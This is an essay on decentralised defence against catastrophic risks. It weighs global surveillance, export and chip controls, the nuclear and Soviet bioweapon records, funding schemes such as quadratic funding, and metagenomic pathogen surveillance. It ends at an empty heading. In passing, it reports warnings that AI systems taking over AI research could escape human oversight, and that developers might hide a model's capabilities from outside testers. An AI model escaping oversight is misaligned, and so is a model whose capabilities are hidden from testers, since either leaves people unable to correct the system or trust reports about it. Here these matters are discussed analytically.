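Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, objects to a global surveillance state even on the assumption that catastrophic risk is all that matters. He points out that many of the deadliest events in history were killings and famines that states inflicted on their own people. A global surveillance state would have reason to crush dissent to stay in power, and to hold back any technology that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want powerful weapons and AI for itself. Nothing in the proposal ensures that its rulers would use their power to prevent catastrophes.

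Good institutions reduce this danger but don't remove it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites the political scientist Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions frequently fail to protect rights in their surveillance programmes. The paper adds that a permanent surveillance regime would itself count as an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers the lasting destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

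Surveillance would also have to be extremely accurate. If there are 8,000 would-be attackers and the system misses one in a thousand, eight get through, and in the pathogen example one is enough. If it flags one in a thousand innocent people worldwide, that is eight million people, or about a thousand for every attacker. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, catching all 8,000 would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

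Tabarrok himself proposes faster progress across many fields. He expects that nearly every dangerous invention can be countered by another invention, so developing more technologies at once makes it likelier that the counter arrives in time. For a bioweapon, the counter might be better vaccines or protective equipment. But an attacker needs to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people nearly everywhere, so the attacker could be ready first even if both were invented on the same day.

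### Restricting only what favours attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule that does not require watching everybody. They would let a technology with both civilian and military uses spread widely if it favours defenders, and have governments restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI often belongs in the second group. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen, which keeps multiplying in the meantime. Power stations and water systems may run outdated software for years because they can't shut down for repairs or because the supplier has gone out of business.

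Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer and the chips, and inspectors would check that the chips are where the owner says they are. A chip could estimate its position by measuring how long signals take to reach it, and shut down in a forbidden country. Developers would also have to protect their trained models from theft and block dangerous requests. These measures target terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might let one of them dominate the rest. They reject a single government monopoly on advanced AI because rivals would have strong reason to attack it.

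The rule is hardest to apply when the same tool favours defenders in some places and attackers in others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that frequently updated software, such as Google's Chrome browser, is more resilient than critical infrastructure. An AI model that finds software flaws could therefore help Chrome's defenders more than its attackers, while doing the reverse for a power station. Because a government cannot release the model for browsers alone, it has to decide which effect is larger or give defenders access first.

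### Must defence succeed in every field?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to prevent human extinction from AI, raises a broader objection. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether accelerating defence could make the world safe if governments regulated AI lightly and powerful models spread. They are pessimistic because defence would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. It would also have to stop attacks rather than just deter them, since the threat of retaliation cannot deter a suicide terrorist.

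Adequate defences in every field would be hard to achieve even if the outlook in each were good. If there were ten relevant fields, each with an independent 90% chance of adequate defences, the chance of success in all ten would be about 35%.

Control faces the same requirement. Governments that kept uranium from terrorists but let them obtain a devastating pathogen would also have failed. A society could also use different methods in different fields, relying on defence where it works and restricting the rest. The objection is therefore strong against abolishing control everywhere, but it gives no reason to keep controls where defences are adequate. Barnett and Scher grant that accelerating defence may avoid some risks.

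They prefer an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt advanced AI development worldwide, followed by a halt that might last decades. Under this plan, they rate the risks of misuse, war and losing control of AI as low, and the risk of ending up with a lasting bad regime or bad values as medium, the same as under light regulation. They rate that last risk as high for a government-led American project to dominate AI, so even these advocates of strong control expect some forms of it to be politically dangerous.

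### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons provide the best case for central control. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Bostrom counted nine nuclear states in 2019 and reported that no terrorist group is believed ever to have had a bomb. South Africa built several and then dismantled them. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

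Nuclear weapons suit central control unusually well because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and takes large facilities, so inspectors know what to count and roughly where to look. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged most countries to accept such inspections. It is hard to say how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, since cost, alliances and fear of attack also discouraged governments from building them. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that export controls helped make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare, but nobody can check what would have happened during the Cold War without those controls.

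Even with that advantage, secrecy did not last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States. Spies helped, but the historian David Holloway, whom Bostrom cites, judged that the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Later, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. New techniques could further weaken the protection the bottleneck provides, which is why Bostrom advises against work on enriching uranium with lasers.

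The few governments that did hold the weapons also remained dangerous. At the peak of the Cold War there were about 70,000 warheads. Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. One later estimate, based on near misses, put the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout the Cold War below 50%, although the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger had always been very low. Limiting the number of nuclear states also does nothing about crises inside them. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch.

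AI chips resemble uranium in some respects. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of them. But a finished model is a file, and someone who steals it does not need to repeat the training, whereas a terrorist who steals a bomb design still needs uranium. Open-weight models may also later offer similar capabilities to everyone. Controlling chips could therefore delay the spread of a capability without stopping it.

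### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The record in biology is much worse. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. It then secretly ran a very large weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed thousands of scientists and technicians.

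In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and inspection would have been harder than it is for nuclear weapons. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and it can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. Supporters of stronger control can fairly say that the convention did not test their idea, because it had no means of enforcement. But they would need enforcement strong enough to work against the Soviet Union, which broke the convention. The Soviet Union was one of the two most powerful states in the world, and no outside authority could have forced its way into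 a Soviet military laboratory.

### Controlling knowledge

Public attempts to restrict knowledge have fared badly. Bostrom gives the example of American agencies that tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* published information about the hydrogen bomb's design despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. More recently, a dispute about whether scientists should publish certain bird flu experiments probably drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

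These examples may exaggerate how often secrecy fails because, as Bostrom points out, a secret that nobody revealed would not appear on the list. Szilard did persuade some colleagues to withhold work on nuclear fission before the American bomb project began. Others refused because they wanted to publish in journals or considered scientific openness sacred. At the time, there were few relevant experts, and Szilard could approach many of them personally. A modern government would have to persuade far more people, any of whom could publish anonymously online.

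Checks on people and materials also have gaps. After somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the United States tightened its vetting of people who work with dangerous pathogens. Bostrom argues that a malicious researcher can get around such rules by going to a country with laxer ones, and that the rules focus on samples although information and technology increasingly matter more.

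### When AI developers decide who has access

Private companies now decide who may use the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced AI models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests and reserve the strongest capabilities for people it trusts. Anthropic, for example, gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

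This arrangement is more flexible than a ban. A student can use such a model to repair a program but not to break into a bank, provided the safeguards can distinguish the two requests. The company can also withdraw access from a customer who misuses the model, which it could not do after releasing the weights.

Developers largely judge for themselves how dangerous their models are and who may use them. OpenAI, for example, wrote the Preparedness Framework it uses to assess its own models. Barnett and Scher ask how governments could stop companies from hiding what a model can do, which a company might do by giving outside testers a weaker version or leaving out key results. Developers' decisions about access also affect competition, since a security researcher who is turned away may lack a tool that a competitor has. Commercial pressure gives companies some reason to be generous with access.

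Restricting who can use a model also doesn't change how the model behaves. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people could lose control of AI if AI systems took over AI research and advanced faster than anyone could oversee. A developer could then cause a catastrophe even if it had vetted every customer perfectly.

### When the centre is the source of the danger

This record solidly supports Buterin's charge that central authorities often create the danger they are supposed to prevent. The Soviet state ran the secret weapons programme, and the nuclear powers built the arsenals that could have destroyed much of civilisation. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, may be another example. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that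 the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

The origin of Covid is more contested. If the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the pandemic may have come from research that officials had approved, perhaps in the hope of preventing pandemics. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals. It kept the other hypotheses open, partly because China had not provided information the group had requested. The case for decentralisation should not depend on how this dispute ends.

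Even the clear examples do not show that wider access would be safer. Fifty nuclear states would probably be more dangerous than nine, and Aum Shinrikyo would have been more dangerous with a Soviet weapons laboratory. But the examples are evidence against assuming that a treaty or licence makes the holders of a capability harmless. They also give reason to doubt any estimate of control's benefits that counts the attacks it prevents but not those the controllers might commit or cause by accident.

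The added danger depends on the powers that each form of control requires. A DNA supplier that wrongly rejects an order delays a scientist's work. An official with access to everybody's freedom tag could find every member of the opposition. Controls on AI chips fall between these two. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new authorisation. A stolen chip would eventually become useless, but whoever issued the authorisations could also shut down the computers of a rival company or a critical newspaper.

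## Which defences need central money or central decisions

Many defences rely on public money, regulators or a few large manufacturers, so a sceptic could say that d/acc only moves central control from dangerous technologies to the defences against them. How much this matters depends on what the central institutions do. A government that pays for a vaccine and lets anyone have it gains much less power over people than one that can confine them to their homes.

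### Why people buy too little protection

Suppose ten tenants share a building's air, and each can buy a $100 filter. The illness each filter prevents is worth $30 to every tenant, including the buyer. If all ten buy one, each pays $100, receives $300 in benefits and comes out $200 ahead. But a tenant who doesn't buy one while the other nine do comes out $270 ahead. Whatever the others do, buying a filter leaves a tenant $70 worse off than not buying one. If the tenants care only about their own costs and benefits, nobody buys a filter, and each misses out on the $200 gain.

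This is free riding, which threatens any protection that costs a person *c* and returns *b* to each of *N* people, when *b* is less than *c* but *N* × *b* is more than *c*.

The tenants' landlord could solve the problem without a national government. The landlord could install ten filters for $1,000 and raise each tenant's rent by up to $300, provided the tenants know about the filters and believe they work. But the landlord can't charge the people whom those tenants would otherwise have infected at work, so that wider benefit calls for money or rules from outside the building.

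### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

Each filter in this example adds to the total protection. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. Sometimes a group gets only as much protection as its least careful member provides. In his example, each landowner on a low-lying island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in at the lowest point. In other cases only the best effort counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

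If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the members' efforts and *X* is the protection they all get, the three rules are:

- sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *X* = the smallest of the efforts
- best shot: *X* = the largest of the efforts

Suppose three towns contribute efforts of 1, 4 and 10. Their protection is 15 under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 10 under the best-shot rule. Another unit of effort helps equally in any town under the sum rule, only in the first town under the weakest-link rule, and only in the third under the best-shot rule. A funder who misjudges which rule applies can therefore waste all the money.

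The rules also affect how tempting it is to free ride. In a weakest-link group, the least careful member lowers everyone's protection, including their own. In a best-shot group, only the largest effort counts, so each member would rather wait for someone else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in laboratory games where players moved in turn. As they expected, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

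The weakest-link result is less reassuring for large groups. The players moved in turn, so they could respond to one another, but a hospital seldom knows how careful its hundred suppliers are. Goodwill may not be enough either, because if each of 100 members independently has a 99% chance of doing its part, the chance that all of them do is 37%.

### Threats to the whole world

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett similarly sorts global public goods into single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. The standard example of a single best effort is deflecting an asteroid. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that if astronomers discovered a massive asteroid 25 years before it would hit the Earth, a single country would pay for the whole effort because its own survival would be worth the cost.

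Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem. As long as the virus circulated in one country, travellers could carry it back to the others, so the campaign had to succeed everywhere, including Somalia, which had the last natural case in 1977. Rich countries therefore had good reason to help pay for vaccination in poor ones. Cutting greenhouse gases is an aggregate-effort problem, because cutting a tonne of emissions has the same effect wherever it happens.

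Even where one country would gain enough from a defence to fund it alone, it may hold back in the hope that another will pay. A review of *Why Cooperate?* argues that, for this reason, goods that one country could provide for all tend to be undersupplied without coordination. An asteroid on a known collision course is an unusually favourable case for action, since everyone knows what is coming and when. No one knows when an engineered pandemic might occur, so a finance minister can keep putting off preparations.

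Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they should not do, as a separate category of public good. This category includes treaties that ban weapons. Central control is therefore also a public good, and governments are tempted to leave the inspections and the restraint to others. A shortage of money for defence is an argument for control only if control is easier to supply.

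Vaccine research comes close to a best shot, because one good vaccine can serve the world. Several laboratories should still try, since nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. A government can pay for all five without having to predict which will work.

### Who pays and who decides at each stage

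The rules for a single defence can differ between research, manufacture, installation and operation. The table shows the usual arrangement at each stage for five defences, though countries vary.

| Defence | Research | Manufacture | Installation | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable mask | Companies pay; regulators certify designs | Buyers pay; companies decide how many to make | The wearer buys one | The wearer decides when to put it on |
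| Vaccine | Governments and companies pay; a regulator approves the product | Governments often order ahead; a few companies decide output | Health services or insurers pay; the patient decides, unless the law requires the vaccine | Nothing to do until the next dose |
| Quarantine | Governments pay; health agencies advise how long it should last | Nothing to make | Governments pay for sites and write the rules | Officials decide who must stay in; people in quarantine may lose wages |
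| Software patch | The software's maker pays, or volunteers give their time | Copies cost almost nothing | The owner decides, or lets the maker install it automatically | The owner lives with any faults |
| Building air standard | Governments and engineering societies pay and draft the standard | Competing companies sell equipment | Regulators decide; owners pay | Owners pay for electricity and new filters; inspectors check |

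Central money appears in most rows, usually at the research stage. It gives the funder real power over which defences exist, but a government that paid for the design of a mask can't stop a particular dissident from wearing one.

Quarantine is the clearest case of a defence that needs central decisions about individuals, because somebody has to order a person to stay in a room and punish them for leaving. People can also isolate voluntarily, and sick pay would help more of them do so. An air standard, by contrast, compels building owners to spend money but requires nothing of the people inside.

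A central decision can also be wrong, and some mistakes are easier to escape than others. Buterin complains that the World Health Organization failed for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. People who disagreed could buy better masks the same day, but a tenant who disagreed with a building code could do little about the ventilation. A central mistake can also do harm much faster. In July 2024, the software company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a faulty update to its security product. Customers had let the company update it automatically because delay leaves computers open to attack.

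Organisations other than governments can write standards. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba gives the example of electricity, which once regularly caused fires and electrocuted workers. Independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories, industry standards such as the National Electrical Code, and public investment helped make it safe. An American town makes the code compulsory by adopting it, and a neighbouring town can adopt a different edition. Such a system is central enough to make buildings safe, but one bad decision does not necessarily affect them all.

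### Made by a few, used by anyone

A product made by a concentrated industry can still make its users more independent, as solar panels do. China makes most of the world's panels, and no household could make one from raw materials. But once a panel is on the roof, its owner can generate electricity without anyone's permission or continued supplies from the factory.

That dependence matters little if the product lasts. If solar panels work for 25 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 8% of them would wear out during a two-year halt in supply. A hospital with a month's stock of disposable masks would run out one month into the same halt. In early 2020 dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies, so foreign governments decided how many masks reached hospitals that relied on imports. Reusable masks reduce this risk because a hospital can buy them years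 ahead and keep them.

New pathogens are a harder problem because nobody can stockpile a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. Once there is one, the few companies able to make it and the governments that have contracts with them decide who is protected first. Buterin's proposal for vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions would help, if it worked. Spare factories in more countries would also help, but somebody would have to pay for them between pandemics.

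A maker can also keep control of a product after selling it. Some solar installations have an internet-connected inverter, the device that converts the panels' current for household use, which the manufacturer can reach remotely. If the inverter accepts remote commands, the company, its government or a hacker could make it stop working. A maker has even more control over software that runs on its own servers, because users never have a copy and the maker can end the service at any time. Central manufacture is therefore compatible with decentralised defence when the product lasts, works without its maker and has other suppliers. A mask with standard filters can meet all three conditions, but a hosted AI model can meet only the last.

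### Paying without a planner

If people buy too little protection, the obvious remedy is for a government to tax them and buy more. Buterin distrusts central authorities in general, and he also objects that central plans often fit present circumstances so closely that they stop working when circumstances change. He accepts that public-goods funding can also reward whatever sounds good, and insiders who know how to get funded. He has helped develop several alternatives.

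*Quadratic funding* uses many small donations to decide how to spend a large pool of money. A project that receives donations *c*₁ to *c*ₙ is entitled to

funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

The donors provide part of this, and the pool provides the rest. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is entitled to 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 would come from the pool. If four people give $25 each, the donations also total $100, but the project is entitled to only (4 × 5)² = $400, of which $300 would come from the pool. One person who gives $100 gets no match. The pool is usually too small to cover every match in full, so the organisers scale them down. If the first two projects shared a pool of $1,020, they would get a tenth of their full matches, or $990 and $30.

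The formula counteracts free riding. Suppose the ten tenants each give $10 towards filters. Their project is then entitled to $1,000, enough for all ten filters, and an extra dollar from any tenant raises this by about ten dollars. Each dollar spent on filters is worth 30 cents to each tenant, so the donor gets back about $3 for that extra dollar. But the tenants have paid only $100 and the other $900 must come from the pool, so quadratic funding still needs central money even though it doesn't need a planner to decide what to fund.

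Gitcoin Grants, which Buterin advised, uses this method, and Gitcoin says it has distributed more than $50 million. This shows that people will use the formula, but it is little evidence of whether donors would choose good defences against a pathogen. The formula is also open to cheating. A single $100 donation gets no match, but someone who splits it across 100 fake accounts can claim $9,900 in matching funds, so the organisers have to check that donors are distinct people.

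Another weakness is that funding depends on popularity. Buterin acknowledges that project leaders have to campaign hard, and that visible applications do better than the obscure components they rely on. This puts defences at a disadvantage, because people tend to notice them only when they fail. The formula also treats attack and defence alike. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin writes that a fully neutral system of this kind would, in the extreme, fund both sides of a war.

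*Retroactive funding* pays for work after it has proved useful, on the theory that it is easier to agree on what helped than on what will help. Investors can support a project early in return for a share of the later reward. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, used this method in January 2024 to award about 500 projects a total of 30 million of its own tokens, then worth around $100 million. A relatively small group of "badge holders" decided the awards. Buterin thinks this makes popularity less important but personal ties to the judges more important.

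Defences are also harder to reward, because a judge can see that people use a piece of software but can't see the pandemic that an early-warning system prevented. Filters that also reduce ordinary influenza leave some evidence of their benefit, but a defence that matters only in a catastrophe may earn nothing until one happens.

*Deep funding* is Buterin's attempt to get money to the obscure components. People are bad at judging the total value of something. In a study he cites, respondents said they would pay about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much, rather than what each is worth to humanity. Their answers are used to map how much of each project's value comes from others. If 40% of a secure messaging program's value comes from an encryption library,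 and half of the library's value comes from a mathematical component, then a $1,000 award to the program is split into $600 for its developers, $200 for the library and $200 for the component.

Jurors could never answer every question about thousands of projects, so anyone can submit an AI model that fills in the whole map, while the jurors carefully answer a small random sample of the questions. The final map is the weighted combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Buterin describes the open market of AIs as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel. The method applies the jurors' judgement to more projects but doesn't improve it, so if they underrate a kind of work, the best-fitting models will also rate it too low. It also has a shorter record than the other two methods, and somebody still has to supply the $1,000.

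### Promising to buy, and making owners pay

An *advance market commitment* is a promise to buy a product at a set price if a company makes one that meets set conditions. If a vaccine would cost $500 million to develop and has a one in five chance of working, the company needs at least $2.5 billion in profit from a success to break even on average. A binding promise of that size gives it a reason to try, and the sponsors pay nothing if it fails.

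The main example is a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which five governments and the Gates Foundation began in 2009. Manufacturers received $7 each for some of the early doses and agreed to sell the rest for no more than $3.50 each over ten years. By about 2020, more than 150 million children had received the vaccines. The case is good evidence that a commitment can get factories built. But companies already sold such a vaccine in rich countries, and improved versions were well advanced in development, so it is weaker evidence that a commitment can get something invented.

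The sponsors also have to specify in advance what they want, which is a central decision. They can describe a vaccine against a known disease fairly exactly. For an unknown pathogen, they would have to pay for something more general, such as a factory that can switch to a new vaccine within weeks, and test from time to time that it can do so.

*Liability* is another way to fund defence. People who cause harm must compensate the victims, so they have a reason to prevent it. For harm involving AI, Buterin considers liability for the user, the company that offers the AI as a service and the developer who built it. He thinks liability for users gives the best incentives, since they decide what the AI does, but some users are anonymous or too poor to pay. So he also suggests liability for the owner or operator of any equipment that an AI takes over while doing something catastrophic, an option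 he considers underexplored.

Suppose a company's computers have a 1% chance each year of being hijacked in an attack that does $10 million of damage to other people. A $20,000 upgrade that halved the chance would save the public $50,000 a year on average, but the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the company were liable for the damage, it would save that $50,000 itself, so it would buy the upgrade. No official would have to decide which upgrade is best. Courts would still make central decisions, but they would do so after the harm and under a general rule, so nobody would need permission to own a computer.

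The incentive fails for owners who can't pay the damages. If the company has only $1 million, it can't lose more than that, so the upgrade saves it an average of only $5,000 a year. The problem is worst for the largest catastrophes, where the damage could exceed any owner's wealth. Compulsory insurance might help because insurers would demand better security, but they can go bankrupt too. Victims would also have to prove which machines the attacker had used. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't reach armed forces and others above the law, and warns that widespread lawsuits would discourage small innovators. A small water company might also know what to fix but have no money to do it.

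### The money committed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the new money for defence comes from organisations at the centre of AI development. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations that run essential services defend their computers. Axios, in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), reported that such organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time to do this. According to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI gives priority to groups including water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software. These are the right defenders to fund where attackers look for the weakest defences.

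OpenAI's $1 billion for defenders is credit for its own products and comes with training and technical support, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Providing the credit may cost the company much less than $1 billion. OpenAI aims to have the credit used up within six months.

OpenAI also decides who receives it. According to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* page, applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. The programme has two tiers, and the more powerful one, Daybreak Red, is for approved organisations that do sensitive work. OpenAI promises all verified US government bodies the ordinary tier at half price, but they have to request Red and pay the standard rate. OpenAI similarly offers its Rosalind model for biodefence to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind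 Biodefense*, 2026).

The sceptic's objection is right here, because the defenders depend on one company. But if a water company uses Daybreak to find and repair a flaw in its software, the repair will still work after the credit runs out. Finding new flaws will then require another grant, another supplier or a model that the water company can run itself. In an open letter of August 2026, more than 100 technology and security companies urged AI developers in general to give defenders access (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*, 2026). If several did, defenders would depend less on any one of them.

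The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gives money rather than credit. Its AI resilience programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Zaremba, covers biology, computer security, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In 2026 Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme. The Foundation's larger figures cover more than this programme. It has promised $25 billion over the long term for resilience and curing diseases together. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, including jobs and community projects.

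These sums are new; the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, worth roughly $130 billion in December 2025 according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Its budget for defence therefore depends on how well OpenAI does, and OpenAI's products contribute to the need for that defence.

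One of its grants gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for unknown pathogens in sewage and nasal swabs, $17.2 million to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains that its laboratory could process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because the consumables were too expensive. The research and equipment were in place, but there was too little money for operating costs. SecureBio adds that a system large enough to protect a country would need significantly more money. For comparison, Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio earlier, and its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a grant of $3.43 million for SecureBio's detection project.

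SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological dangers. It says that the grant can fund only its detection work, that a separate team with its own budget does the testing, and that the Foundation accepts that the grant gives it no influence. These precautions are sensible, but they would be less necessary if the money came from an independent source.

Some investors expect defence to pay for itself. In late 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which designs antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens. The company had raised $36 million in total by September 2026, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*. Its likely customers are governments and health systems, so it may still depend on public budgets.

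ARPA-H, a US government agency for medical research, is also directly funding systems that detect and reduce pathogens in indoor air, through a programme called BREATHE (ARPA-H, *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*). CMM's *Researchers Named to Advance IAQ, Smart Buildings* gives the initial commitment as up to $156 million over five years, or about $31 million a year, if the teams meet their targets. The programme funds the research, but building owners would have to pay for any resulting systems.

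Governments can also withdraw funding. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against Covid. The projects were worth almost $500 million, more than three times the total BREATHE commitment. Companies could still develop mRNA vaccines, but any that had counted on the department's money had to find another backer or stop.

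## Whether detecting attacks requires watching people

Air filters work even if nobody has noticed an attack, but many other defences can start only after someone detects one. How much detection intrudes on people's lives depends on what is monitored. A laboratory that tests a city's sewage may learn that someone in the city has measles, while a government that tracks every phone learns who visited a clinic, a mosque or a journalist.

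Watching the environment means sampling sewage or air for signs of the attack itself. Watching materials and transactions means recording who buys or moves particular goods. Watching people means collecting information about what identifiable individuals do and say.

| Task | What somebody has to watch |
|---|---|
| Filtering air | Nothing |
| Noticing that a new pathogen is spreading | Sewage, air or pooled swabs |
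| Stopping a dangerous DNA order | Orders and customers |
| Tracing a patient's contacts | Identifiable people, for a few weeks |
| Finding a plotter before the attack | Identifiable people, possibly everyone |

### How sequencing finds an unknown virus

Most sewage testing looks for particular viruses. The usual test, PCR, uses probes that bind to a genome chosen in advance, so it tends to miss anything new. It can even miss a strain of a familiar disease. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin, only one of which sewage testing found. The missed strain had caused about 5% to 10% of American cases in 2025, according to *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

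*Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample instead. A treatment plant collects incoming sewage over a day, and a laboratory extracts the genetic material and concentrates the viruses. A machine reads a billion or more short fragments, and software compares them with the genomes of known organisms and flags dangerous matches. The software can also flag a fragment that matches a known virus for only part of its length, which may be a sign of engineering. With enough data, it could flag any sequence that keeps doubling in abundance, even one that nobody recognises. People review what the software flags, though SecureBio (2026) now gives the clear-cut cases to AI models, which has cut the reviewers' work by about 80%.

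The main difficulty is that very little of the material in sewage comes from human viruses. Suppose one read in ten million comes from a new virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it, infections double every week, and the software needs 100 viral reads to raise an alarm. A laboratory that sequences *n* reads a week will have collected about *n* × 10⁻⁷ viral reads by the time 1% of people have ever been infected, so it needs a billion reads a week to raise the alarm at that point, and 100 billion to raise it at 0.01%. At $900 per billion reads, the sequencing would cost about $47,000 a year to detect the virus at 1% and $4.7 million a year to detect it at 0.01%.

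Real costs vary far more than this. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined infection rates with 481 wastewater samples from four earlier studies. The table gives their estimates of the yearly cost at one site of detecting a virus like the one that causes Covid.

| Method | Alarm at 1% ever infected | Alarm at 0.01% |
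|---|---|---|
| Read everything, cheapest study | $144,000 | $2 million |
| Read everything, most expensive study | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |
| Enrich for listed viruses first | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

Enrichment uses probes to pull out the genetic material of about 40 respiratory viruses. This makes early detection of those viruses cheap, but it may make the system worse at finding an unexpected one. The first two rows give the relevant figures for an unknown virus. Grimm and colleagues attribute much of the variation to differences between sewers and laboratory methods, so better methods might reduce costs considerably. Influenza was too rare to appear in the ordinary samples.

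Human viruses were about 13 times more abundant in pooled aircraft wastewater than in city sewage, according to SecureBio's *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*. Nasal swabs contain even more virus. If 1% of people had caught a Covid-like virus in the past week, about one sequencing read in 5,000 from a pool of 200 swabs might come from it. However, somebody has to persuade 200 people to give a swab.

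In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, Grimm proposes a national American system that would cost up to $100 million a year, or roughly 30 cents per resident. The plan includes $44 million for swabbing travellers at 20 airports and $10 million for testing aircraft wastewater at six. In his simulations, swabbing detects a new respiratory pathogen before 150 in every million air travellers are infected, and wastewater testing detects it before 400 in every million are. These rates are for travellers, not the whole population, and no real outbreak has tested them.

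None of these methods needs a record of who is ill. Swab donors can be anonymous volunteers, but their samples contain their DNA, so Grimm wants laboratories to remove human sequences before publishing the data.

Sampling the environment may even detect outbreaks better than monitoring people's bodies. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (2026), Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues modelled an outbreak in a deployed military population to compare environmental sampling with wearable sensors and symptom reports. For a Covid-like virus, environmental sampling improved detection most, followed by the sensors. Both lost much of their advantage over symptom reports when the disease spread very easily, made people infectious quickly or gave nearly everybody symptoms.

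### What was running in 2026

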